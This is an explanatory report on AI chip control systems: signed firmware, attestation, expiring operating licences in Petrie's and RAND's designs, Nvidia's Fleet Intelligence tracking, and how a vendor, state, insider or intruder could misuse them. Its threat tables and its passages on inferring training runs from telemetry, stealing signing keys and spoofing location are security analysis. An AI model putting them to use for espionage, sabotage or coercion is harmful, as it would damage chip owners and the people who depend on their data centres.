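# Espionage, sabotage and coercion through AI chip control systems

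## What a chip control system consists of and who could misuse it

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted their export to China, and it has tightened the rules several times since. Those rules apply mainly at the point of sale. Afterwards the buyer can resell the chip, ship it abroad or rent it out, and neither the company that designed it nor the agency that allowed the export can reliably tell where it went. A chip control system is an attempt to solve this problem. It consists of hardware, software and secret keys that let someone other than the owner keep tracking a chip, approving its software or stopping it. The same equipment creates a lasting channel into the owner's data centre, and whoever holds or steals that channel may use it for other purposes.

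### Why sellers lose sight of their chips

Nvidia rarely deals with the people who end up running its products. It sells chips to computer makers, who combine them with other companies' components and sell the finished machines to data centres and cloud providers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described this chain to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes his testimony that smuggled chips came "from our customers' customers' customer". Huang has an obvious interest in this account, since a long supply chain spreads the blame, but the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had described much the same problem two years earlier.

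CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre. Inspectors found the chips at the location listed in the paperwork, and the smuggler then shipped them to China. Enforcement depends on exporters checking each buyer against the Entity List, a blacklist maintained by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Registering a new shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, while investigators may need years to connect it to a crime and add it to the list. Because officials cannot tell harmless buyers from fronts, they apply the controls to whole classes of chip, so many legitimate customers must also apply for licences.

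Chips attract this attention because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easily copied and so much harder to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why hardware is different. A large training run is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, sellers can refuse to supply chips, regulators can count them, and a handful of firms dominate the main steps of production. There are also relatively few chips to control. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

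Smuggling is the most urgent reason to control chips after sale, but there are others. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a reliable location check could spare third countries from new export bans, since the US could see whether chips had left those countries. They add that officials would need very high confidence before rolling back existing bans. Governments might one day use the same mechanisms to verify a treaty on AI development. Manufacturers also have a commercial motive. Some customers have bought Nvidia's cheaper gaming processors in bulk and wired them together for AI training, in breach of the company's terms of service, and a vendor that could detect this could stop it.

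### The basic parts

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and governs how it runs. If a chip accepted any firmware, its owner could remove the controls by loading a version without them. To prevent this, manufacturers include a root of trust, a part of the chip that is fixed at manufacture and determines which software and signatures the chip accepts.

It decides by checking a digital signature, which can be illustrated with very small numbers. Suppose a manufacturer multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11, to get 33. From the primes it calculates two exponents, 7 and 3. Raising a number below 33 to one of these powers and then the other, keeping only the remainder after division by 33 each time, gives back the original number. The manufacturer keeps the exponent 7 as its private key and puts the public key, which is the exponent 3 together with 33, into every chip.

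Now suppose a new firmware file has the fingerprint 4. (Real systems compute a long fingerprint, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one character of the file.) To sign the file, the manufacturer raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The chip receives the file and the signature, raises 16 to the power of 3 to get 4,096, divides by 33 and is left with 4. That matches the fingerprint, so the chip loads the file. If someone changes the file on the way and its fingerprint becomes 5, the signature still yields 4, and the chip rejects it. A forger would need the 7, which anyone who can split 33 into its primes can easily work out. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to split those.

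The public key inside the chip doesn't need to be secret, because it can check signatures but cannot make them. The system's security depends on the private key, so manufacturers arrange their keys in a chain, with a root key at the top that certifies all the others. A valid signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the file is harmless. A chip will load a destructive update if the right key has signed it.

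Attestation runs the same procedure in the other direction. The chip signs a statement about its identity or software with its own private key, and an outsider checks the signature with the matching public key. Telemetry is a stream of operating data, such as temperature, power draw, load and location, and may come with or without attestation. Nvidia's tracking software, for instance, provides telemetry for three generations of chip but attestation for only the newer two, as Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* reported. The generation with telemetry but not attestation is Hopper, which includes the H100.

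The last part is the operating licence, a signed permission that expires and without which the chip slows down or stops. The authoriser issues the licence, and could be the manufacturer, a regulator or a group of states. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) sketches one way to combine these parts, with a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. At each check, the module would confirm that the firmware is valid and up to date and, where the rules require a licence, that the licence is current. If either test failed, the module would block the chip.

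### Three separate powers

Arguments about these systems often go wrong because people use "control" to mean different things. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty mechanisms by whether a regulator wants them for monitoring, verification or enforcement. To judge how someone might abuse a system, it is more useful to ask what whoever holds the controls can do to the chip. The power to authorise determines what the chip accepts, the power to observe determines what it reports and to whom, and the power to disable determines whether it runs.

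A system can have one of these powers without the others. Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, observes chips, but Nvidia described it at its introduction in December 2025 as a read-only tool that cannot modify them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted that even if Nvidia used the software to find its smuggled chips in China, it could not use it to switch them off. The iPhone is an everyday example of the power to authorise. Its hardware prevents unapproved applications from being installed, and this check does not require any report on what the owner does with approved ones.

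Offline licensing, one of the main proposals, can disable a chip without observing what it computes. As CNAS describes it, the chip uses up its licence as it performs operations, and throttles or turns off when the permitted amount runs out. The authoriser knows how much work it has permitted but need not learn what the work was.

These separations are not permanent, because the power to authorise can undo them. Whoever signs the firmware can sign a new version that reports more than the old one did, or that stops the chip under some condition, within the physical limits of the circuits. CNAS proposed, as a short-term step, that firmware updates could bring an early form of operating licence to exported chips. The power to disable can in turn reinforce the power to authorise. The think tank's later paper lists forcing users to keep updating their chips among the purposes of offline licensing.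 The stated aim of patching security holes is sensible, but it also means that an owner who distrusts an update cannot decline it and keep using the chip. A data centre can therefore judge its exposure better from who signs its firmware than from a list of the functions its chips had on delivery.

### Who could abuse them, and how

Much of the engineering work on chip controls assumes that the attacker is the person holding the chip. Ansari, for example, grades attackers as commercial firms, non-state groups and nation states, and asks how well a mechanism would withstand each. CNAS warns that commercial security features are mostly not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and wants them hardened. But when someone abuses the control channel, the chip's owner is the victim. Hardening that stops a smuggler from removing a lock also stops a lawful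 owner from removing it if the authoriser turns hostile.

Four kinds of party could plausibly misuse a chip control system. The vendor has access to the control channel by design. The vendor's home state can gain access through law or by putting pressure on the company. An insider at the vendor or the authoriser has access to keys or servers for work, but no right to use them for private ends. An outside intruder has to break in, and the most capable intruders are foreign intelligence services.

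Espionage means taking information without the owner's consent. Sabotage means damaging, slowing or corrupting the owner's work. Coercion means threatening to do harm or withhold permission in order to extract something. The examples in the table are hypothetical and show what the three powers would allow if a system contained them.

| Abuser | Espionage | Sabotage | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Reads load data to learn when a customer is training a model that competes with its own | Signs an update that quietly slows the chips of a rival | Holds back licence renewals until a customer accepts a higher price |
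| Vendor's home state | Orders the vendor to hand over the location and load of foreign data centres | Has the vendor send faulty firmware to a foreign military laboratory | Threatens to let another country's licences lapse during a trade dispute |
| Insider | Copies a customer's chip inventory and sells it | Uses a signing key at work to approve a destructive update | Threatens to cancel a company's licences unless it pays a ransom |
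| Outside intruder, such as a foreign intelligence service | Breaks into the telemetry server and maps a rival state's computing capacity | Steals a signing key and stops chips at the start of a conflict | Proves that it can halt a country's chips, then demands a concession |

Espionage requires the power to observe, or the power to sign firmware that adds it, and generally works best when the victim doesn't know about it. Sabotage requires the power to authorise or disable chips. Coercion, unlike the other two, works only if the victim knows about the power and believes the other side will use it, and a threat can succeed without anyone ever stopping a chip. These systems are usually defended on the grounds that they are open and documented. Openness does help against secret spying, but it does nothing against coercion and may even make a threat more credible.

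The best precedent concerns espionage. The Clipper chip, a device from the US National Security Agency, was promoted as improving security but, according to CNAS, contained a built-in back door through which officials could reach private data. CNAS cites it as an example of bad design and holds that good designs need neither secret monitoring nor back doors. That is a fair point about espionage, since a chip can prove a narrow fact (such as that it is not in China) and reveal little else. It is less reassuring about sabotage and coercion, where the harm comes from a signing key or a licence working exactly as designed, but in the wrong hands or for the wrong reason. Other supporters of controlling computing power acknowledge risks of this sort. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of strategic and commercial information and the concentration of power, while O'Gara and colleagues warn of government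 surveillance and of the damage a successful attack could do once AI runs essential services.

### What exists in December 2026

Most entries in the table depend on powers that no government has yet written into AI chips. Location and inventory software is already in use. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence covered over 100,000 data-centre chips and announced that it would require the tool for non-US "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI computing. The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal duty but would give nobody a means of switching chips off, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) noted. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Act was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Operating licences for AI chips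 remain a proposal, although CNAS says some chip firms already sell licences that let them deactivate particular features remotely. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, plans a bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it connects. Off-switches in the silicon itself exist only as designs. Ansari cites one assessment that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms, and another that estimated full development would take 18 months to four years, with four more years before such chips were widespread enough to matter. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post of August 2025, Nvidia denied that its chips contain such mechanisms, stating that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

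## How an operating licence keeps a chip running

Ansari calls a design by James Petrie, a researcher affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, the most detailed proposal for operating licences and off-switches. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes placing thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block performs a simple step that the chip needs to work, and stops performing it unless the block has recently received a licence. In the earlier CNAS sketch, a single hardened module checked the licence, so an attacker who defeated that module could run the chip without a licence. In Petrie's design, the attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

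### One licence cycle

When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero, so the step it controls does not work. Each block generates a nonce, a random number meant for a single use. A small controller on the chip collects the nonces, and the owner sends them to the authoriser. If the authoriser approves, it signs each nonce with its private key, and that signature is the licence. The block checks the licence using a public key in its own circuitry and, if the signature is valid, raises its allowance by a set amount. Each operation then lowers the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops until it receives a licence for a new nonce.

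The small numbers that illustrated firmware signatures also show what the nonce is for. Suppose the authoriser's private key is again the exponent 7, the public key is 3 together with 33, and a block generates the nonce 5. The authoriser raises 5 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and sends back the remainder, 14. The block raises 14 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and is left with 5, so it adds, say, 1,000 operations to its allowance. When those run out it generates a new nonce, 8. If the owner submits the old licence again, the block still gets 5, which does not match 8, and the allowance stays at zero. The right answer is now 2, and only someone with the private key can work that out. (Petrie uses a different signature method, based on elliptic curves, but it does the same job.)

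The step that a block controls can be very simple. Petrie's minimal example is a switch that reads the first digit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for a 0 and right for a 1. Other blocks could handle some of the chip's addition. He argues that a fault in any one part of an AI chip makes the whole computation faulty, so a smuggler would gain little by disabling a few blocks. This also helps a saboteur, who may need to upset only a few blocks to spoil the chip's results, rather than defeat the thousands that keep it locked. Petrie accepts that flaws in the blocks could stop legitimate use, but expects the methods chip designers already use to test other components to keep that risk down.

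### Why the chip stops by default

This arrangement is a deadman's switch, like the handle in a train cab that applies the brakes when the driver lets go. Petrie rejects the simpler option of a switch that waits for an "off" command, because nobody can reliably send one to a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and offline. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls the expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, since the owner controls what information reaches the device and could block any order to stop. Blocking messages does not help against a deadman's switch, because it also blocks the licences that keep the chip running.

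Supporters see this as the main attraction of licensing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a "pause button" that governments or international bodies could use to halt large-scale AI development even after the chips were in use.

A refusal and a breakdown look the same to the chip's owner. The chip stops in the same way whether the authoriser has refused a request, gone offline or lost its signing key, or someone has cut a cable. An authoriser could therefore put pressure on an owner by not replying, without sending a hostile command, and might pass the refusal off as a technical fault.

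### Every restart needs the authoriser

The blocks lose their allowance whenever the chip loses power. Petrie (2024) had already explained the reason for a similar rule in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. To keep its remaining allowance through a shutdown, the chip would need memory that it could rewrite but its owner could not. Otherwise, the owner could save a copy of a full allowance and restore it repeatedly.

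Data centres restart chips for repairs, for updates and after power failures. Under the 2025 design, a chip needs a fresh reply from the authoriser after each restart before it can do any useful work. To cope with a broken connection, Petrie proposes issuing licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers with storage devices as a fallback. But long licences protect only chips that stay on. If a data centre loses its power and its connection together, its chips restart with no allowance, however much they had left. A cut-off could therefore take effect when a chip next restarts, before its licence would otherwise have expired.

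In two of the variants that Petrie sketches for extra security, restarts would use up a resource the chip cannot replace. One variant builds each nonce from the block's identity and a counter instead of a random number generator, and permanently marks one bit of memory for every licence used. He suggests 2,000 bits, which would cover daily licences for five years (1,825) and leave 175 for restarts. Because these nonces are predictable, an authoriser could in principle sign several in advance and give the owner spares, which it cannot do with random ones.

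The other variant uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence reveals 50 of them. Petrie assumes about 100 licences over five years, after which at most half the bits have been revealed. A forger would then know about 25 of the 50 bits needed for the next licence and would have to guess the other 25. This would take up to 33.5 million guesses, or about a year at one guess per second. The estimate assumes that chips rarely restart. An owner with an unreliable electricity supply would use up the secret bits sooner.

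### What the blocks would cost

The blocks take up little silicon. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates at roughly four transistors each, and one published random number generator needs only about 70 transistors. Petrie therefore estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would add about 0.5 per cent, which is consistent with his claim of less than 1 per cent. Other drawbacks are harder to quantify. Thousands of extra blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout, and a leading chip designer would have to agree to include them. Ansari also sees a weakness in the blocks being exposed across the surface of the chip, with no single tamper-proof enclosure around them.

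Each nonce is 128 bits long, which allows about 340 trillion trillion trillion values. A repeated nonce would let an owner reuse an old licence, so Petrie estimates in a footnote how many licences might already exist when a block generates a new nonce. He assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, two licences per block per day, and five years of use. He gives the total as 36 trillion, which would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip, but the factors he lists multiply to 3.65 trillion. The correction lowers the chance that a new nonce matches an old one from about one in 10<sup>25</sup> to about one in 10<sup>26</sup>. The chance that any two nonces match over the five years is about one in 50 trillion. These odds hold only if the numbers are truly random, and Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in case someone biases one of them.

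Under the footnote's assumptions, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day, would need two billion signatures daily from the authoriser, or about 23,000 a second. The authoriser would need machines that sign around the clock, so it could not keep its key locked in a vault and use it only rarely. Those machines would be an obvious target for theft.

### A version for chips already in use

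The 2024 design needs no new hardware. The manufacturer would send out a firmware update that makes the chip check for a licence each time it starts. The licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance measured in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, enough for just under six days at two billion cycles a second. The chip checks the regulator's signature, confirms that the file names the right chip, and accepts only a licence number higher than the last one it used. It then records the new number and counts down the allowance. At zero, it stops and checks for another licence.

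The chip must already have three security features. It must reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. It must have memory that the owner cannot easily alter, to hold its identity and a record of used licences. It must also have rollback protection, a counter that only goes up and sets the oldest firmware version the chip will accept. Once the licensing firmware is installed and the counter has moved past the earlier versions, the owner cannot reinstall them. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product documentation that the H100 has all three features, although it is unclear how much secure memory is left for recording licences.

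Petrie estimated that engineers could produce a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that the system could be in use within a year. Two years later, operating licences remain a proposal. One obstacle is that owners would have to install an update that restricts their own chips. Petrie suggests compelling them by law where possible. Otherwise, the US could make the update a condition of the favourable treatment BIS gives some buyers' future purchases, or the manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty. Both alternatives would put pressure on owners before the first licence expired.

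The chip loses any unused balance at power-off here too, but it can store several licences in advance and so restart without the authoriser. A stock of licences would protect the owner against an outage or a hostile refusal, but it would also let the owner keep running the chip after the regulator had stopped approvals. Petrie lists stockpiling among the attacks on the system and suggests that regulators demand signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. If the chip lacks suitable memory, he proposes instead that it send a fresh random request at each start, which makes every restart depend on the authoriser again.

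The two designs also differ in who has final control over licensing. In the firmware version, the manufacturer signs the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key. The manufacturer could therefore replace that key or remove the licence check by issuing a new release. In the 2025 design, the factory builds the public key permanently into the circuits. This prevents later substitution, but it also means that a buyer whose relations with the authoriser break down cannot switch the chip to another authoriser unless the manufacturer built in more than one key at the start.

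### RAND's scheme and Intel On Demand

Petrie built on offline licensing, a scheme that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published in January 2024. "Offline" means that the chip can check a licence without a permanent connection. O'Gara and colleagues note that the meter that tracks use could count clock cycles, energy, arithmetic operations, traffic to memory or traffic between chips. That choice affects which customers the limit restricts. A cap on traffic between chips, for example, would restrict someone training a large model across thousands of chips much more than someone running small jobs on one.

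According to Ansari, a chip in RAND's scheme falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. A job that normally takes a day would take more than three months, and a cluster of 100,000 chips would do the work of 1,000. That would end most commercial use, but the owner might still be able to save work in progress or diagnose the fault. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest another way to limit the disruption, which is to let a chip without a licence always carry out a basic set of safe actions, though someone would have to decide which actions count as safe.

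The H100 already has counters for several of these quantities. Ansari considers adapting them the cheapest way to add metering, but also the weakest against a determined attacker. Engineers built the counters to find faults, and firmware can access them.

The closest commercial equivalent is Intel On Demand, which Ansari cites as commercially viable and similar to RAND's scheme. TechSpot reported that Intel announced the idea in 2021 and sold server processors with some features locked until customers paid to activate them. According to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*, Intel offered it on two generations of its Xeon processors but not on the next. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reported that the project's public code repository closed to changes in November 2025, apparently because Intel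 had ended the programme.

Intel's experience shows that a manufacturer can ship processors that respond to licences. It is weaker evidence of whether customers would accept licences for AI chips. Intel charged for extra features on a processor that worked without them, and the idea was still unpopular. An AI chip's basic function would depend on its operating licence, and a regulator could impose that licence on customers who had no say.

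### What the authoriser gains and learns

| Design | Power the authoriser gains | What it learns from licence requests | What an air-gapped user must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie, 2025: blocks in the silicon | Can stop a chip when its allowance runs out or at its next restart | How many blocks need licences and how often | Carry nonces out and licences back in, at every renewal and after every restart |
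| Petrie, 2024: firmware update | Can stop a chip once its stored licences run out | Which chips are in use and for how long; optionally the owner, purpose and location | Send out the chips' identity numbers and load a batch of licences |
| RAND: offline licensing | Can cut a chip to 1 per cent of its performance | How fast the chip uses up whatever the licence meters | Bring in a new licence before the old one runs out |

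The timing of licence requests can show how a chip is being used. In the 2025 design, each operation reduces the allowance, so frequent renewals suggest a heavy workload, and a burst of requests outside the usual rhythm suggests a restart. The 2024 design counts clock cycles, which mainly show how long the chip was on.

A random nonce also does not identify the chip that produced it. A licensed owner could pass on nonces from a smuggler's chips as if they came from its own, and the authoriser's only evidence would be the number of requests. The authoriser would therefore have a reason to ask for more, such as signed proof of each chip's identity. Petrie also proposes blocks that use secret keys shared with the authoriser, which work only if the authoriser knows which block it is dealing with.

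The authoriser can also require information as a condition of renewal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a regulator could tie renewal to reports of a chip's activity or location, or to proof that it complies with limits on its use. An owner who declined to report would lose the use of the chip. An authoriser that can disable a chip can therefore also monitor it, even if the licence mechanism itself collects almost nothing. Petrie envisages later versions in which licences cover only approved workloads or particular model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the blocks keep a signed log of the computations they allow. An authoriser with those features would know far more about its customers' work than one that only renewed a time limit.

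Air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks, often belong to military laboratories and others with secrets to protect. All three schemes can serve them, because someone can carry licences in on a storage device. The 2025 design resists smuggling best but is the most awkward for lawful owners of these sites, because someone must also carry data out each time. Petrie puts the nonces at about 10 kilobytes and concedes that this may raise fears of leaks. The fears are reasonable. Encrypted data looks random, so a security officer could not tell by inspection whether a batch of nonces contained something else. At 1,000 blocks a chip, a site with 100,000 chips would send out 1.6 gigabytes in every round. The firmware design needs only a list of identity numbers, unless the regulator also demands proof of use.

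### Who should hold the key

Petrie's security goals include preventing anyone from exploiting the blocks to stop legitimate use, secretly take data from chips or manipulate their computations. To guard against tampering during design or manufacture, he recommends auditing the final design, then dismantling a sample of finished chips and imaging their circuits. These checks could reveal a hidden addition to the hardware, but not an authoriser's intention to refuse a licence, because that intention doesn't change the chip's circuits.

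Petrie's paper doesn't cover how the authoriser should make its decisions, but it mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as candidates for the role. In 2024 he thought chip manufacturers should probably not decide, because they have a conflict of interest (refusing a customer could bring them bad publicity, for instance), though they could distribute licences that a regulator had approved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows for signatures by a "counterparty", which under a treaty could be a rival government.

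Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a licence from any one of several governments would be enough to keep a chip running. An owner refused by one government could apply to another, so no single government could stop the chip by withholding a licence. The arrangement would also help smugglers, who would need to persuade only the most lenient government.

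## What tracking data reveals and who can obtain it

Operating licences are still a proposal, but Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already records where chips are and how heavily they are used. Export officials mainly want to know whether a chip is still in the country the buyer declared. The service records much more than that because Nvidia designed it to help data centres run smoothly, and the extra data would interest a spy.

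### How a reply time limits a chip's location

A common proposal for locating chips is to time a message, because satellite navigation is of little use inside a data centre, where walls and metal racks block the signal. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes a method that uses trusted "landmark servers" at known places. A server sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with signed proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the reply took.

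Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres out and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore. It can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is more than 1,900 kilometres away, or on the mainland, which is farther still.

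A second server narrows the area. Bangkok is about 1,400 kilometres from Singapore. If a server there gets an answer from the same chip in 8 milliseconds, the chip is also within 800 kilometres of Bangkok. It must lie where the two circles overlap, in a lens about 400 kilometres wide and 1,100 kilometres long. The lens is roughly a tenth the area of the Singapore circle, and more servers would shrink the area further.

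Real networks are slower than this because cables take detours, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. These delays make the chip seem farther away than it is. If the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from Singapore, the signal needs only 3 milliseconds to travel, and the other 7 widen the circle's radius from 300 to 1,000 kilometres. The circle still contains the chip. An owner can widen it further by delaying the answer, but cannot shrink it, because no message can travel faster than light.

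Radio links and some newer types of fibre carry signals at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would draw the Singapore circle at 1,500 kilometres, which still excludes Hainan. A more serious problem is that someone who extracted a chip's private key could set up a device near Singapore to respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

A fast reply can rule out smuggling, but a slow one doesn't show that a chip has been smuggled. A chip that replies after 40 milliseconds could be up to 4,000 kilometres away, a range that covers most of South-East Asia and much of China. The delay could be due to smuggling or to a congested network.

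According to Transformer, engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. TRT World reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built its own version, which estimates a chip's position from communication delays between it and servers that Nvidia runs. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia has not explained how it will verify location during audits.

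Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* defines a compute zone as a group of machines in similar locations, such as one data centre, state or country. The operator can type in the zone's label when enrolling a server or leave it blank, according to Nvidia's *Usage*. The label is poor evidence against smugglers, because they could enter the wrong country. Honest customers will usually enter the right one and may even name the building, so the label could show quite precisely where their machines are.

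### What Fleet Intelligence collects

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. Nvidia described it in a technical post in May 2026. The agent reads each chip's load, power draw, temperature, errors and connections to other chips. It also reads the state of the server, including its processor, memory, disks, network and operating system, according to Nvidia's *Architecture*. It streams the readings to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, where the customer can log in and view graphs for one machine or the whole fleet. The service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period, according to Nvidia's *Settings*.

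On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the service can also check that a chip is genuine. The agent collects measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration, and the chip signs them with a certificate that depends on Nvidia's root of trust. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the customer requests it. For Hopper chips such as the H100, the service has to rely on what the server reports, which a dishonest owner with full control of the server could alter. Even on the newer chips, the signed evidence covers the chip's identity and configuration and does not show that the reported compute zone is correct.

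Nvidia also collects some data for its own use. In the May post, it said the service would "continuously gather anonymous signals and other metadata" about faults across all its installations to predict failures. It did not say how long it would keep that data.

The tool's stated coverage of over 100,000 chips is small compared with the hundreds of thousands Nvidia says it runs in its own cloud business, DGX Cloud. Coverage will grow because Nvidia has begun to require enrolment. In early November 2026 it made enrolment a condition for cloud companies in South-East Asia that want to become official partners, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* noted that Nvidia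 had not said whether existing partners would also have to enrol.

On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to neoclouds everywhere outside the United States. The purpose, as quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, is to let customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that it disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. It is also unclear whether auditors would receive a single report or could view the live dashboard, and whether a customer that must enrol may still shorten the retention period.

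The announcement also changed the tool's stated purpose. In December 2025 Nvidia had presented it as an optional service for keeping chips running. A year later Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had developed it "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

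### From telemetry to intelligence

No known case shows anyone spying with Fleet Intelligence data. The uses in this table are inferences from what the service records.

| What the service records | What an analyst could infer | What could mislead the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of enrolled chips | The size of a company's fleet and how fast it is growing | Servers the company has not enrolled |
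| Load and power over time | When a training run starts and ends, and how large it is | Dummy jobs, or many small jobs running together |
| Errors and downtime | How much computing capacity the company loses to faults | Faults in other equipment that stop healthy chips |
| Compute zones and network addresses | Which site holds which chips | False labels, or traffic sent through another country |
| Versions of drivers and operating systems | Which known security holes are still open | Other defences that block an attack |

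Load and power data are probably the most revealing. A company's inventory might show 2,000 servers with eight H100s each, or 16,000 chips. Suppose nearly all of them go from almost idle to almost full power within an hour and stay there for 60 days, apart from short dips when the whole group stops at once. That looks like a single large training run, in which thousands of chips work in step and a fault in one can halt the rest. Chips that answer questions from the public would be busier during the day than at night.

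The analyst can then estimate the total computation in the run. An H100 performs up to about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in a number format common in training, and large runs typically achieve around 40 per cent of that maximum. Over 60 days, 16,000 chips would perform about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Meta reported 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, so the analyst could guess that a model of about that scale was coming. If the true efficiency were 30 or 50 per cent, the estimate would be 2.5 or 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, still close enough to be useful.

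The telemetry could reveal the date and size of a company's next model, which a competitor would pay well to know, and a government might too. It would not contain the training data, the method or the finished model. Nvidia says the agent collects only machine telemetry and state data, and anyone can inspect its code to check.

Software can do some of this analysis. Researchers have trained programs to recognise types of computing job from the MIT Supercloud dataset, a public collection of monitoring records from a university cluster, and the programs were 95 per cent accurate. However, nobody was trying to disguise a job. An owner who wanted to fool the program could run pointless calculations to smooth out the power draw, or divide a training run among several sites.

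That limit matters more for treaty verification than for espionage. Unlike a government hiding a forbidden training run, a company that doesn't suspect anyone is watching has no reason to use extra electricity and computing time to disguise its work. Even so, 95 per cent accuracy can produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are of interest, and the program misjudges 5 per cent of each kind. It would flag 95 of the jobs of interest and 495 others. A spy looking for the largest training runs could discard most of the false alarms by checking how many chips each job used and for how long.

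Location data could also help a saboteur choose targets. A circle 1,000 kilometres across is too wide to lead anyone to a data centre, but satellite pictures, planning documents and electricity contracts already reveal many of the large ones. Outsiders have much more trouble telling what is inside a building and which building matters most in a given month. Someone who combined compute zones with load data could work out both.

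Removing names from the data gives only limited protection. In 2018 an Australian student noticed that an anonymous map of exercise routes, published by the fitness company Strava, showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan, because soldiers had been recording their runs. A large group of AI chips is also distinctive, since few organisations own 16,000 of one type. An anonymous record of faults in such a group might identify its owner to someone who already knows roughly who has bought which chips, although that depends on the details Nvidia removes before keeping the record.

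### Who could obtain the data

Nvidia has the easiest access because it runs the servers that receive the data. Infobae, citing Bloomberg, reported that the tool does not require customers to share their location with Nvidia or the US government by default. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Neither report explains how this is possible when the service runs in Nvidia's own cloud. Perhaps customers can leave the zone label blank, or Nvidia keeps its staff out of their accounts. Either way, the load and power readings would still be on Nvidia's servers.

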